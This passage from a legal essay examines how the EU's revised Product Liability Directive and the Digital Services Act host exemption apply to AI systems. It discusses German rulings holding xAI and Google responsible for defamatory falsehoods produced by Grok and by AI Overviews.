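Danda is more cautious and expects trouble because the directive refers to product safety law, which sometimes assigns responsibility differently. A manufacturer could try to narrow its liability by narrowing the product's stated purpose. If the manual for the Leipzig robot said "daylight use only", the manufacturer would argue that the operator was responsible for using it at dusk. The pedestrian could reply that Article 7 also takes account of reasonably foreseeable use, and that a grocery delivery company will foreseeably use the robot at dusk on winter afternoons. Danda also reports that contributors to Ebers and colleagues largely agree that the new disclosure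 and proof rules are unclear in places, although some of the rules resemble what national courts already do.

In his own chapter, Ebers considers whether the directive enables follow-on actions, which are damages claims that build on a regulator's earlier finding. These claims would rely on the presumption that a product is defective if it breaches safety rules. If an authority found that the robot's software violated the AI Act, the pedestrian could use that finding to show a defect. This would give the Act some of the private enforcement that the RAILS authors had found lacking in the draft, but only where a breach causes a kind of damage the directive covers.

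### The law in December 2026

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. Danda concludes that the Product Liability Directive will matter more because no European reform of fault liability for AI accompanies it.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply the directive. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, dates the German parliament's vote to 8 October. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the act passed and applies from 9 December. The act is Germany's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989.

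The act covers apps, cloud services and AI systems, and takes account of the manufacturer's continuing influence through updates. It exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. Nicolas adds that if the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person may be able to sue the importer, a supplier, a fulfilment company or an online platform. According to *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation on the government's bill by the medical technology association BVMed, the reform also drops the old caps on liability.

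The new rules apply according to when the product reached the market or entered service, not when the accident happened. The directive originally covered products from after 9 December, which excluded those from that day. In May 2026 a correction, Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), changed the date to 8 December. If the Leipzig robot entered service on 5 December 2026, the pedestrian would have to rely on the old law even for an accident in 2028. German courts will therefore have to apply both sets of rules for the next few years, to machines that may look identical.

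Product liability now also covers the loss of private data. Ebers and colleagues report Danda's warning that this could include digital assets, extending liability to losses that used to count as purely financial. Product liability still doesn't cover damage to reputation. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, that person has to rely on other law, and the operator may try to invoke the protection that EU law gives online platforms.

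### What the Digital Services Act requires of platforms

Article 6 of the DSA protects hosts, which are services that store information for their users. A host is not liable for a user's illegal content as long as it doesn't know about the content, or removes it quickly after finding out. A host loses this protection against damages claims if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. Article 8 prohibits authorities from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor everything they store.

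A host usually learns of illegal content through the notice procedure in Article 16. It must let anyone report content electronically, stating where the content is and why it is illegal. The host is treated as knowing of the illegality if a diligent host could recognise it from the notice without a detailed legal examination. For example, a restaurant owner who reports a review may have to explain how the host could tell that the reviewer never ate there.

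Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess systemic risks at least once a year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and minors, and take reasonable measures to reduce these risks. They must assess a new function before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. A very large social network that adds a chatbot may therefore have to examine whether the chatbot tends to defame people, even if no one has complained.

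RDi's overview of the DSA is about compliance, while the dispute over chatbots concerns the more basic question of whether the exemption for hosts applies at all.

### Whether a chatbot's operator is a host

Operators have a reasonable argument for the exemption. A chatbot answers only when a user asks, and the operator cannot read millions of answers in advance. The operator is in much the same practical position as a social network, so it should have to act only after someone reports a false answer.

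The wording of Article 6 does not support them, because it protects the storage of "information provided by a recipient of the service", and the user of a chatbot usually provides only the question. If a user copies a false answer into a post on a social network, the network is a host because the user supplied the post. The company whose model wrote the answer is in a different position because the user did not supply the answer. Some cases lie in between, such as when a user types a false accusation and tells the chatbot to turn it into a letter.

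German courts have so far approached the question mainly through the right of personality. Section 823 protects this right, which also covers the reputation of companies and associations. In February 2024 the Kiel Regional Court held a business information service directly responsible after its software wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets.

In LG Hamburg (2025), the Hamburg Regional Court dealt with a case about Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In August 2025, Grok gave a user a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included a campaigning association said to receive a large share of its money from the federal budget. The association denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. heise online's *LG Hamburg* identifies the parties as Campact and Grok's developer, xAI.

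The court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, which had offered no evidence that the statement was true. It rejected the idea that readers don't take AI output as fact, because Grok itself describes its answers as fact-based. On responsibility it needed only two sentences: xAI runs the account and has at least adopted the statements as its own by presenting them there. The order doesn't mention the DSA, so it is a weak precedent on the exemption for hosts. (The copy in beck-online opens with an AI-generated summary. By the court's reasoning, C.H. Beck would probably have to answer for a defamatory mistake in one of these.)

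The fullest discussion is in LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May 2026 on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results. Two Munich publishers found that Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a company name plus the German word for "scam". That search produced an overview that began with "yes" and accused the publishers of dishonest practices. The overview had mixed them up with unrelated companies, and its first source was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

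Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically and had to act only when notified of an obvious violation. The Federal Court of Justice had given search engines that protection in 2018, because the internet would be unusable without them and they cannot investigate every page they list. The Munich court found that neither reason applied. People can use a search engine without AI overviews, and Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it. Google also pointed out that users can follow the links and know that AI makes mistakes. The court answered that a statement's maker isn't excused because users can check it, and that an overview nobody could rely on would be of little use.

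The court therefore treated the overview as Google's own content, refused the exemption in Article 6 and granted most of the injunction. It was also concerned that if Google was not responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue over a falsehood that wasn't obvious at first sight, because the linked websites had never made the accusation.

This reasoning is convincing for statements that appear in none of the sources. It is less clear what should happen when an overview accurately repeats one false web page. The court relied partly on the overview's own wording and structure, which would make Google responsible there too, but the Federal Court of Justice urges restraint before finding that an operator has adopted someone else's content. The court also considered that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint. It didn't have to decide this because the publishers had complained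 on 2 February, first by email and then through Google's form, and Google had not compared the text with its sources. If higher courts did require a complaint, operators could still wait for one, but they would then have to check the facts even when the error wasn't obvious.

The exemption matters less for injunctions than for damages. Under Article 6(4), a court can order even a host that qualifies for the exemption to stop a violation, and the Hamburg and Munich cases were both about injunctions. Neither decision binds other courts.

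Open sources record no RDi case note on either decision, though the Munich ruling is an obvious subject for one. The published text of the Munich judgment lists *Kommunikation & Recht* and the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift*, but not RDi, among the places that printed it. RDi could still have published a comment later.
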